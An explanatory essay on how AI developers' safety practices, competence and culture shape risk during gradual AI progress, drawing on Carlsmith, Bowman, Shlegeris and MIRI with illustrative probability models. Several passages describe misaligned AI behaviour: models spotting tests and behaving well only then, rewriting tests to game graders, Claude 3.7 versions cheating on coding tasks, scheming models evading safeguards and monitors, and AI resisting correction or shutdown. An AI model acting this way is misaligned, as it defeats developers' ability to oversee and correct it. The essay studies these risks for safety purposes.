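# How AI developers' safety practices and competence affect the risks of gradual AI progress

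## What developer competence means and why gradual progress makes it matter

A few companies, known as frontier developers, build the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their models write software, solve research problems and act on computers with less and less supervision. These abilities could also cause serious harm if someone used a model to build a weapon or break into a network, or if a model pursued goals its developers never intended. In the worst case, which researchers call loss of control, the developers would be unable to stop the model.

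Researchers disagree about how much the outcome depends on developers' own care and skill. AI abilities have so far improved in many steps, each a modest advance on the last, so developers have repeated chances to find and fix dangerous faults but may also miss them each time. Some researchers conclude that careful developers can advance AI safely. Others think no company can be careful enough, or that competition and outside institutions will determine the outcome whatever any one company does. "Careful" refers to several different qualities in this debate, and a company can have some without the others.

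### Practices, competence and culture

Safety practices are what a developer does to find, prevent and respond to dangerous model behaviour and misuse, such as testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards. Developers publish some of these practices in a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards each capability requires. Organisational competence is a developer's ability to carry out its safety plans correctly and to notice when it has not. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how staff treat risk, bad news and pressure to hurry. The idea has a long history in hazardous industries.

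The founders of a hypothetical AI company sincerely worry about AI risk. Before employees may use a new model, the company's framework requires a team to test whether the model can break into computer networks. A model that scores above a set level stays behind extra safeguards. The team runs the tests on schedule, but a script still points to last month's version of the model. The scores therefore describe a weaker system, and the new model goes into daily use without the safeguards it needed.

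The developer had good intentions and a sound practice, but its staff made two errors of competence. Someone set up the script wrongly, and nobody asked why a stronger model had scored no better than its predecessor. If an engineer does notice the suspiciously low score just before a launch, the developer's culture determines whether she reports it and whether her manager stops the launch. She may have learned from earlier launches to keep such doubts to herself.

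Someone reading the published framework could not tell this company from one that runs the same tests properly. Outsiders who want to know more rely on risk reports, in which a developer argues how dangerous its models are, and on embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) planned to assess the risk of loss of control for each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. The invented case supports this approach, because testing the model would not have revealed that the company had tested the wrong model.

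### Small steps and sudden jumps

In a sudden jump, AI would go from manageable to dangerous, perhaps within weeks. The developer's preparations would have to work the first time, on a system unlike any it had studied. Competence would still matter, but the developer would need all of it before the jump.

When capabilities grow gradually, developers have time between models to build better tests, and they can study earlier models, where a fault may appear in a weaker form. Some failures will also be survivable. If a weak model deceives its users, the company is embarrassed and has to fix the model, but it can find out why the deception happened. These opportunities help only developers that use them. A developer learns nothing from an incident it doesn't investigate, and a method that works on a model weaker than its overseers may stop working on a stronger one.

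Developers also have to decide whether to go ahead with each new model, so small differences in competence add up. Suppose that each of twelve successive models contains one dangerous fault, and that a developer's checks have the same chance of catching each fault, independently of the others. A developer with a 99% chance per model and one with a 90% chance would look much the same over a single launch, but the first has about an 89% chance of catching all twelve faults and the second has about a 28% chance.

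Real faults are more varied than this, since most are not catastrophic and staff can still find a missed one later. The catch rate will also change, because practice should raise it while more capable models may lower it by making faults harder to see. Much of the disagreement about careful developers is about which effect is larger.

### Carlsmith's model

In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, describes a developer's task as keeping its capability frontier within its safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful systems the developer has built or deployed so far, and the safety range is the most powerful systems it can build or deploy safely.

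Three factors decide whether it manages to. Safety progress widens the range, for example through better control over a model's motives or tighter limits on what a model can reach from the computer it runs on. Risk evaluation means finding out how dangerous a system is, and so how close the frontier is to the edge of that range. Capability restraint means holding back from building or using systems beyond the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a lamp that melts slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and they need the patience to wait until the lamp has melted the slime (restraint).

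Developers' ability to measure risk is a worry at the moment. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents investigate 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what models can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave well only for the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring ability is getting harder too. A patient developer with excellent safeguards can still run into danger if its measurements are wrong, as happened to the invented company.

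Carlsmith lists the model's simplifications. Capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of degree, and a developer that could build a system safely may still build it unsafely. The last point matters most for judging companies, because a safety range describes what a developer can do at its best. Organisational competence determines how much of that range it can achieve reliably.

A further distinction separates what people can change from what they cannot. The problem profile is how hard safety turns out to be: whether ordinary training tends to produce models that scheme against their makers, for instance, or how much usefulness a developer gives up by keeping a model's reasoning readable. Nobody chooses it. The competence profile is how well people respond, and they can improve that. The overall chance of avoiding failure adds up the possibilities:

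P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure | profile)

How much a developer's competence matters depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance the problem is easy, a 40% chance it is middling and a 30% chance it is very hard. A careful developer succeeds 99%, 80% and 5% of the time in those cases, and a careless one 97%, 30% and 1%. Overall, the careful developer has about a 63% chance of success and the careless one about 41%. The middling case accounts for 20 of the 22 percentage points between them. Someone who is confident that the problem is easy, or that it is close to impossible, therefore has little reason to care which company is in charge.

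Carlsmith means the competence of a whole civilisation, including its regulators and the general health of its institutions. One company's competence is only part of that, and a cautious company may operate alongside a reckless one.

### Graders, chains of thought and use inside the company

Many of the faults a developer must catch come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Pretraining loss measures the model's average prediction error, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.

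The next stage is reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. The model attempts a task many times. A grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. The grader may be a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or another model that marks answers against a list of criteria.

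A model learns whatever the grader rewards, which can differ from what the developer wanted. If a grader checks only that the tests pass, rewriting the tests earns the same score as repairing the code, so training encourages both. One engineer in a hurry can cause this without intending to.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought gives staff, or a monitoring program, a chance to spot a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. This check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model will do. If the grader also scores the reasoning, training favours reasoning that looks innocent, whether or not the behaviour improves. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) tested how readily models can shape their chains of thought on instruction. A small amount of extra training raised the average rate at which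 four models followed these instructions from 2.9% to a still low 8.8%, on tasks unlike those in the training data. At the invented company, a rule against grading the chain of thought would not help if a wrong setting sent the grader the whole transcript.

A developer's own staff use a model before customers do. They may give it access to the company's code and computers and have it work on the next model. A model with a hidden fault could then damage its successor's tests or training before its own release. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) links to OpenAI's account of a breach of its own research infrastructure on July 19, during an evaluation.

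The models a company uses internally can be much more capable than the ones it sells. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, identifies three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, in charts that Kaplan published in December 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. Tests that a company runs only before release would come too late for models like these.

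### How gradual progress has been

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. The rate for models without such training was 6 points a year. Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of 53 days apart. The largest gain from one record to the next was 6 points, and no other was much above 3. By this measure progress is gradual, but an index point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger, so a 2-point rise could be the one that lets a model break into a well-defended network.

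Progress looks more abrupt when measured by pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed them for METR. The figures cover 13 models and measure loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

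Models can become much more capable while their loss barely changes, so this does not mean that AI is becoming capable seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though later training improved the models a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The break in the curve may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of human research then took effect at once. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and notes that the sample of code is small.

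gw's explanation, if it is right, is less reassuring than it sounds. A backlog that clears all at once is one of the ways in which progress inside a single company can stop being gradual while the industry's line stays smooth. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread running since 2024, finds something similar in the Epoch index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and the industry-wide trend shows only the earlier change. Each company has to keep up with its own curve.

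AI may itself be part of the cause. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026 and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Probably more than half of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

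The argument that gradual progress is a safeguard depends on small steps and enough time between them. Judging by the public record, the steps are still small, but the time between them is shrinking. In the six months a safety team might need to build and check a new set of tests, the best index score would have risen 3 points at the older pace, compared with 7 at the pace since 2024. AI can also do some of the safety work, which may make up for part of the lost time. But as Carlsmith argues in a later essay on restraint, even if AI systems do most of that work, how much time they have still matters.

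## The view that careful developers can make gradual progress safe

People who hold this view think a developer that moves in small steps can tolerate some mistakes, as long as it notices them early and is willing to stop. They rarely claim to know how to build a safe superhuman AI.

### Starting early and climbing slowly

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a well-known version of the argument in 2023. He wrote that the safest course is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive soon and then improve slowly. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Altman only outlined the argument, and sympathetic outsiders have filled in most of the steps.

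People who hold this view first claim that gradual progress is safer than rapid progress. Governments tend to act after a problem appears, so they need time between the first alarming systems and the dangerous ones. Researchers also hope to use each model to help check its successor, which should work best when the successor is only slightly stronger.

The case for starting early is less obvious. Progress might be faster if it started later. If it were equally slow either way, a later start would be better, because everyone would have longer to prepare. But if developers stopped for ten years while factories kept making chips, whoever started again could use all the accumulated hardware at once, and AI might improve suddenly. Researchers call this stock of unused capacity a compute overhang. Rivals may also find it easier to agree on a slowdown while only a few companies lead the field and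 most of them accept that the risk is real.

Starting early leaves less time to prepare. Supporters answer that a month during gradual progress is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can by then experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Even so, the safest available path could be too dangerous to take. The argument also holds only if the technical problem is manageable and the leading companies slow down together once their tests find something alarming. Supporters have said least about the last condition.

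Critics reply that nobody can simply choose a slow climb, because the speed of the climb depends mostly on the technology. Companies have more control over when it starts, so a company that accepts the argument for an early, slow climb may hurry now and find later that it can't slow down. Nearly four years after Altman wrote, the climb has started early, and the recent acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic is a reason to doubt that it will be slow.

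### A careful company among less careful ones

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a different case in 2023. He prefers to talk about a playbook for AI risk rather than a plan, because a plan suggests that everyone fails unless several unlikely things go right. His playbook is a set of four measures that each help a little if they go a little well. One of them is to have a company that keeps up with its competitors while worrying much more than they do about AI with the wrong aims.

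Such a company could earn money and spend it on safety research. It could develop good security and governance practices, which other companies would copy more readily after seeing them work. Its staff would gain experience and standing that they could later take to another company or to government. Karnofsky also thinks the company need not speed up the whole field much, provided it never releases anything more advanced than its competitors already have. That condition is demanding, and a company that sells the best model on the market no longer meets it.

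Karnofsky calls this the trickiest of his measures and the one with the most potential to backfire. Until AI is dangerous, a company's leaders can always argue that they must move fast and raise money now to matter later, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether that argument is sincere or an excuse. He knows of no fail-safe way to decide how far to trust them. He also disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns large stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

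### Catching faults instead of preventing them

Neither argument explains what a careful developer would do in practice. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a fairly concrete answer in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Alignment is the problem of making a model's aims match what its developers intend. Bowman doubts that anyone will soon understand it well enough to predict whether a given attempt will work, but he thinks developers can get by without that understanding if they are good at noticing when an attempt has failed.

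The developer trains a model by ordinary methods and audits it at several points during training. Some auditors use interpretability, which means examining the model's internal activity for signs of hidden aims. Others use red-teaming, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. If anyone finds a warning sign, staff look for the approximate cause, perhaps by reading training logs or testing earlier saved versions of the model. They then rewind the training as far as necessary and try again with that cause removed. Once the audits find no warning signs, the developer starts using and selling the model but keeps monitoring it. If a new warning sign appears, staff look for the cause again. If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should change its plans and try to explain why the problem looks so hard.

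Bowman hypothesizes that this loop will reach a clean result after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model with a clean result is very likely to be aligned. The second claim matters more, because a developer can always get a clean result by using bad tests.

Bowman defends it by describing what a misaligned model would have to do to escape detection. It would need to plan harmful acts without leaving any trace of the plan in its written reasoning or in the internal activity that researchers can read. It would have to keep this up while testers altered its inputs and internal states at will, and also tell real opportunities for harm from the many fake ones. No single test is reliable enough, but Bowman expects that half a dozen good ones would catch any dangerous model of roughly human-expert ability. If the tests fail independently, six that each miss half of all dangerous models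 would together miss only one in 64. But if a single trick defeats all six, they are no better than one test.

His evidence was reasonable for its time. In a trial at Anthropic, several different auditing methods revealed important facts about a model that ordinary testing did not readily show, although he notes that the conditions were favourable. He also knew of essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing before release would clearly have missed. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people would learn of a fault that every test missed only after it had caused visible trouble. He also counted on models having difficulty recognising tests of their conduct, and recent models have become better at this.

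His one example from a real product is modest. Auditors found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partially fixed the problem. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* includes a similar view among its main claims, that detection is more important than prevention. In the Claude case, detection was more successful than the repair.

Bowman acknowledges that retraining a model because it failed a test slightly favours models that can pass that test without being safe. How much this matters depends on how common aligned models are to begin with. For illustration, suppose that half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, 49% produce a misaligned one that the tests catch, and 1% produce a misaligned one that passes. The developer needs about two attempts on average to get a model that passes, and that model has a 2% chance of being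 misaligned. If only 5% of attempts produce an aligned model and 1% still produce a misaligned one that passes, the developer needs about 17 attempts on average, and the chance of misalignment rises to 17%. A long run of failures should therefore make a developer more suspicious of its first success. Bowman thinks excellent and varied tests might stay reliable through thousands of rounds of retraining, but that a set of only two or three tests might become unreliable within a handful.

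The method also takes time, and rewinding an expensive training run may waste a lot of computing power. Many warning signs will be ambiguous, since testers can't always tell an error from a deliberate pattern of bad behaviour. Bowman expects a developer's response to depend partly on its rivals, and thinks a long investigation is wiser when others aren't already taking much greater risks. He limits the proposal to early systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert. A model much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways round the tests that no human tester would think of.

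### Help from the models themselves

Bowman hopes that at that later stage, well-aligned early systems will do much of the safety research for their successors. AI companies commonly plan on something like this. An obvious objection is that a developer who wants the help because it doesn't know how to do the research may not be able to recognise good work. Critics expect the AI to produce "slop", meaning work that is subtly wrong and hard to tell from good research.

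The researcher who posts as joshc tries to answer this in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He proposes that human graders score how an AI investigates a question rather than whether they agree with its conclusion. They would check whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes and whether it notices what it doesn't know. The graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. To test the result, the developer could withhold everything written after 2020 from the training data and see how many later discoveries the AI makes on its own. joshc concedes that none of this works if the AI is only pretending to seek the truth. The first trustworthy assistant therefore still has to come from something like Bowman's loop.

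There is now some experimental evidence that AI can repair alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers propose training methods and data to fix ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities, and the improvement carried over to a test that had not been used in the work. But public tests can already measure all ten failures, so the result leaves open how well automated researchers would handle a fault that nobody has a test for.

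In a comment under joshc's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, guessed that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from 50% to 5% if people did a very good job of carrying out huge amounts of ordinary machine-learning research once they had powerful AIs to experiment on. He gave no calculation and said the size of the reduction was unclear. The critic he was answering thought a nine-tenths reduction couldn't be right, because the various techniques would tend to work or fail together and people would make mistakes in carrying them out.

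### Twenty steps

These two complaints matter because a developer has to notice a fault and then hold back the launch, and many companies may be better at one than the other. The earlier made-up example of twelve launches combined both steps into one.

Suppose that AI capabilities rise through 20 steps and that the new model at each step has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous fault. The developer avoids disaster only if it detects the fault and then holds back until it has a fix. Let f be the chance of a fault at each step, d the chance of detecting it, h the chance of holding back after detection and n the number of steps. If the steps are independent, then:

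P(no disaster) = [1 − f × (1 − d × h)]^n

A careful developer that detects 95% of faults and holds back 95% of the time has a 0.975% chance of disaster at each step, and about an 82% chance of getting through all 20 steps safely. A careless developer that detects 60% of faults and holds back half the time has a 7% chance of disaster at each step, and about a 23% chance of getting through all 20.

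Independence flatters the careful developer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its tests are blind to the kind of fault that matters, and that they stay blind at every step. In that case it survives only if no fault ever occurs, which has a chance of 0.9^20, or about 12%. With b as the chance of blindness, the formula becomes:

P(no disaster) = (1 − b) × [1 − f × (1 − d × h)]^n + b × (1 − f)^n

The careful developer's 82% falls to about 68%. The table adds a few variations.

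| Detects a fault | Holds back | Chance that tests are blind throughout | Chance of no disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 0% | 82% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% | 23% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| 95% | 95% | 20% | 68% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 20% | 73% |
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 75% |

On these numbers, care matters a great deal even when the tests may be blind, since the careful developer is still 47 percentage points ahead. But the careful developer gains slightly more from halving the chance of blindness than from cutting its ordinary misses from 5% to 1%, which favours Bowman's half-dozen different methods over refining a single one. Even perfect tests would raise the careless developer's chances only from 23% to 36%, because it ignores half of what it finds.

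The example assumes that every uncaught fault causes a disaster, which overstates the risk, and that a developer that holds back always finds a fix, which understates it. It also assumes that both developers have the same 10% chance of a fault, although a careful developer should create fewer faults.

### When small steps make people careless

Gradual progress may itself make developers less careful. Each new model is only slightly stronger than one that caused no trouble, so a full evaluation starts to look like a formality. The more often nothing goes wrong, the less reasonable a request for another month of testing seems. A series of small increases in capability also has no obvious point at which to stop and review the risks. Projects with a single dramatic moment of danger have less of this problem. For example, physicists worked out before the first nuclear test whether the explosion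 could ignite the atmosphere, and CERN had scientists review whether its particle collider could cause a catastrophe.

If the careful developer in the example lets its detection rate fall by two percentage points a step, it will catch 57% of faults by the twentieth step. Its chance of avoiding disaster drops from 82% to about 57%, even though it never relaxes its rule about holding back.

Dividing progress into small steps doesn't make it safe by itself, either. If the developer made the same progress in one leap, it would have about an 88% chance of at least one dangerous fault, but it would face only one check. If that check were as good as the careful developer's usual one, and finding any fault led the staff to fix them all, the developer would avoid disaster about 91% of the time, which is better than 82%. The small steps are safer only if the leap pushes the detection rate below about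 84%, which it may well do because the system would be so unfamiliar. Still, the whole benefit of going gradually comes from better detection and from what the staff learn along the way. A developer that rushes its tests because the steps are small gives up that benefit while still facing 20 chances to fail.

A company can guard against some of this by comparing each model with the last one it tested fully, so that several small steps together eventually trigger a required evaluation. It then again needs restraint to avoid moving the threshold.

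### Ten people inside a careless company

This view assumes that developers are at least trying to be safe. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks safety researchers should also plan for developers that aren't. Shlegeris (2025), *Ten people on the inside*, sorts developers by how much risk they accept. The most cautious would want less than a 1% chance that their AIs escape in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model is trying hard to get round the safeguards. Shlegeris doubts that competition will let companies meet this standard. He thinks even fairly reasonable developers are more likely to be in a huge rush and to implement their safeguards less carefully. Other developers would be rushed, bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put in much effort. His extreme case is a developer in a war for survival that considers losing to its AI no worse than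 losing to its enemy.

Shlegeris first published this list in *Buck's Shortform*, a thread of his short posts, where Adam Scholl objected to the word "reasonable". Scholl argued that rushing to build a superintelligence isn't reasonable, even if the developer does it slightly less dangerously than someone else would. Shlegeris replied that the word fits a person who minimises total risk given their situation, and that he had human-level systems in mind. Scholl still thought a company in that position should say that it is making the best of a terrible situation, so that nobody assumes it has things under control. Shlegeris agreed, and said he expected companies to keep misleading people about the absolute level of risk.

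In his most developed scenario, ten employees at a careless company are seriously worried about misaligned AI. The company claims to care about the risk but does little about it. The ten have little influence, but like many start-ups, the company lets people do things without much permission, and their managers will tolerate them as long as that is easier than firing them. Their safeguards have to require few resources and cause little inconvenience to everyone else, because colleagues will remove anything that gets in the way of their own work. The safeguards can still be complicated if only the ten have to deal with the complexity.

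Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such a company. They could gather evidence of danger to change their managers' minds, add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape, or work on producing a model that people can safely rely on. He wants outsiders to help by designing safeguards that the ten could adopt. If one careless company is far ahead, he suggests that more responsible companies should perhaps prioritize research the leader can use over reducing the risks from their own models. Greenblatt told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the safety community had focused too much on optimistic scenarios, although much of the risk comes from desperate ones.

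The commenters disagreed about what the ten could get done. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. Greenblatt, who had persuaded him to raise his estimate to that figure, noted that ten researchers out of about a thousand suggests 1%. He thought they could get more by proposing projects that managers would find sensible for other reasons, such as monitoring how staff use the models. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also started from 1% but guessed 0.3%. He argued that the ten wouldn't be a team that needs much computing power, and that the company would presumably value their work less than other researchers' work.

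Another commenter pointed out that 3% is probably more than OpenAI once promised its own team working on controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time, spread over four years. That is 5% of the original stock each year, or 2.5% of the total once the company has doubled its computing power. A careless company seems unlikely to give more than that to people working on a problem it doesn't care about.

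Shah didn't think the exact share mattered much, because people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" the ten could do without making someone's work harder. In a large company, even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting people. The commenter who had doubted the 3% agreed, and added that once a system barely works, engineers move on to something else and resist any change that might break it. Shlegeris thought Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated, and said that he himself was mostly thinking of models used internally. Shah guessed that most employees at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree with him that information flows badly.

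The commenters also discussed who the ten would be. Shah saw no reason to assume the team would be well chosen, and thought ten random safety researchers probably wouldn't accomplish much. Someone agreed, and said at least some of the ten would need political skill that is uncommon in the field. Someone also suggested that management might stop hiring such people because they cause trouble, or might move the riskiest work to a small trusted group that excluded them.

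In the 20-step example, suppose the ten raise the careless company's detection rate from 60% to 95%, but managers still hold back only half the time. The chance of avoiding disaster rises from 23% to 34%. If they instead leave detection unchanged and limit what models can reach, so that a fault that gets through leads to disaster half as often, the chance rises to 49%. That is more than perfect tests would achieve. This supports Shlegeris's preference for safeguards that work even when a model is misaligned and the company uses it anyway, a situation he considers quite plausible. In his thread, he suggests that an early scheming model might have only about a 1% chance of escaping each time it tries, even from a fairly irresponsible company. At that rate, it would need about 69 attempts to have a 50% chance of escaping, so a company that investigated failed attempts would have many opportunities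 to act.

Safeguards that limit a model's access are also the kind most likely to annoy engineers who want it to have that access. Shah did think the ten could manage one measure, monitoring internal use after the fact instead of approving each action in advance. He expected it to make some people's work a little harder, but thought the ten could win them over by adding analyses that the company would find useful anyway.

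## The view that no developer can be careful enough

Bowman limited his method to early systems with roughly human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of mental work. They think no amount of care would let today's companies build it safely. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, and Soares is its president. They made their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a long online supplement.

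*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page of the supplement, makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The technical claim is that no team using anything like present methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. The competence claim is that even if some team could, an AI company would almost inevitably fail to do so. If the technical claim is right, better staff and a better safety culture can help only by convincing a project's leaders to stop.

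The technical argument is that training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its behaviour looks right, but nobody can yet read the model's aims from those numbers. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) compares the likely result to human evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat because it led them to good food, but after they invented junk food, it led them to that instead. An AI whose aims had drifted in this way would have reason to resist correction, since almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody changes it or switches the AI off. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

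Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is insoluble. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible for human scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

The competence claim depends on different evidence. MIRI points out that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI ten months after announcing it, and that the team's leader accused the company of cutting corners on safety. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against assuming that such wealthy companies must have better plans than they show. They give the example of banks, which still demand short passwords full of symbols years after the author of that advice apologised for it. They think companies that look incompetent at something that hardly affects their profits usually are incompetent at it. The example is evidence against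 hidden competence, but it doesn't establish how competent any particular AI company is.

### Six requirements

In November 2017, an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good project would look like. MIRI later published his answer, almost unedited, as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. It describes several levels of performance on each of six requirements, from "token" to "adequate" and sometimes beyond. The companies it discusses have changed a great deal since, but the requirements still give the claim about competence some specific meaning.

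**Trustworthy command** requires that everyone with legal or practical control over the AI, including the whole governing board, understand how hard and dangerous alignment is. Yudkowsky wanted a board that wouldn't object if the technical leaders kept a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to give the AI away. A project fails if an owner who thinks AI will be friendly by default can overrule the people who know better. Outsiders can find out who appoints the directors, but they can't easily learn what the directors believe or whom the engineers would obey in a crisis.

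**Research closure** requires staff to withhold discoveries that would help less careful groups catch up, and to share them internally only with people who need them. Failure can look like ordinary scientific openness, and someone will always argue that another group would publish the idea in six months anyway. What former employees tell their next employer is harder to check than what the company publishes.

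**Operational security.** Stealing the code unnoticed should take unusual effort, even for a major government. Yudkowsky asked for background checks like those for access to government secrets, and for guarded servers with no outside connection. Outside experts can test security by trying to break in, though their failure wouldn't prove that a better-funded attacker would fail too. Outsiders can check part of the standard without inside access, since a company that serves its most powerful model to customers over the internet plainly doesn't meet it.

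**Commitment to the common good.** Yudkowsky expected whoever controlled the first powerful AI to have a veto over later uses of the technology. He therefore wanted leaders who care about everyone's welfare and who wouldn't act on every idea that seems good to them. Leaders who want to rule wouldn't meet this standard, and neither would those who merely agree with noble-sounding statements. He considered mission statements weak evidence of commitment. A company's past sacrifices are better evidence, but it made them when far less power was at stake.

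**Alignment mindset.** At least one person must be able to invent new safety measures and foresee how they would fail, and must have enough authority to get them used. Everyone else must expect the work to be extremely hard. A failing project may have a busy safety team whose results are either obvious or wrong. Yudkowsky calls this requirement "the real killer" because people who lack the skill can't recognise it in others. That applies to outside assessors too. He thought that only he and the researcher Paul Christiano were even candidates, so the standard is hard to use for anyone who doesn't already trust his judgement.

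The project needs enough computing power, talent and private knowledge to stay about two years ahead of everyone else, so that it has time to work on safety. Even a conscientious company doesn't meet this requirement if a rival is close behind. Outsiders can roughly compare companies' released models, but including unreleased ones might change the results.

In Yudkowsky's view, a project must meet all of these thresholds at once. Excellent security doesn't help if the board orders a reckless launch, nor does a trustworthy board if someone steals the code. Merging two projects doesn't average their qualities either. If only one screens its staff thoroughly, the combined project still has people who weren't thoroughly screened. MIRI wrote in 2017 that it believed no existing project met all its conditions, according to a MIRI staff member discussing Yudkowsky's list.

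He also describes a project's prospects as a logistic curve, an S-shape that is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. If q is a project's overall quality and t is the quality the problem demands, a simple version is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − q))

A project 8 units short of what it needs has a 0.03% chance of success, and a 2-unit improvement raises that only to 0.25%. The same improvement raises the chance from 27% to 73% for a project 1 unit short. Yudkowsky placed both OpenAI and DeepMind in the "basement" of the curve for alignment mindset. If he is right, competence matters enormously, but the differences between today's companies matter very little. He doesn't say how to measure q or t, though, and someone who thinks the companies are near the steep part of the curve can use it to argue that a small improvement would greatly raise their chance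 of success.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a careful developer can learn something by practising on weaker models, but they doubt that this is enough to prepare for the threshold. Developers can study and correct an AI's failures while it is too weak to defeat them. Once an AI is strong enough to do so, a serious failure leaves nobody to study it, so the lessons learned from weaker systems have to work on the stronger one.

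*A Closer Look at Before and After* gives the example of testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still throw him out, so the trial doesn't show what he would do with an army. Developers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it has a chance to take over, but they would only learn how an AI weak enough to fall for the trick behaves. A good theory of how AI minds work might let them predict a stronger AI's behavior from a weaker one's. Nobody has such a theory, and its first full test would be on an AI that could actually take over.

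Yudkowsky developed the argument further in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), mostly with examples from space engineering. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, because the lander could no longer receive a correction. A decade later, NASA lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours slowly collected in its pipes during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had learned from earlier probes, but its ground tests hadn't reproduced such a long flight.

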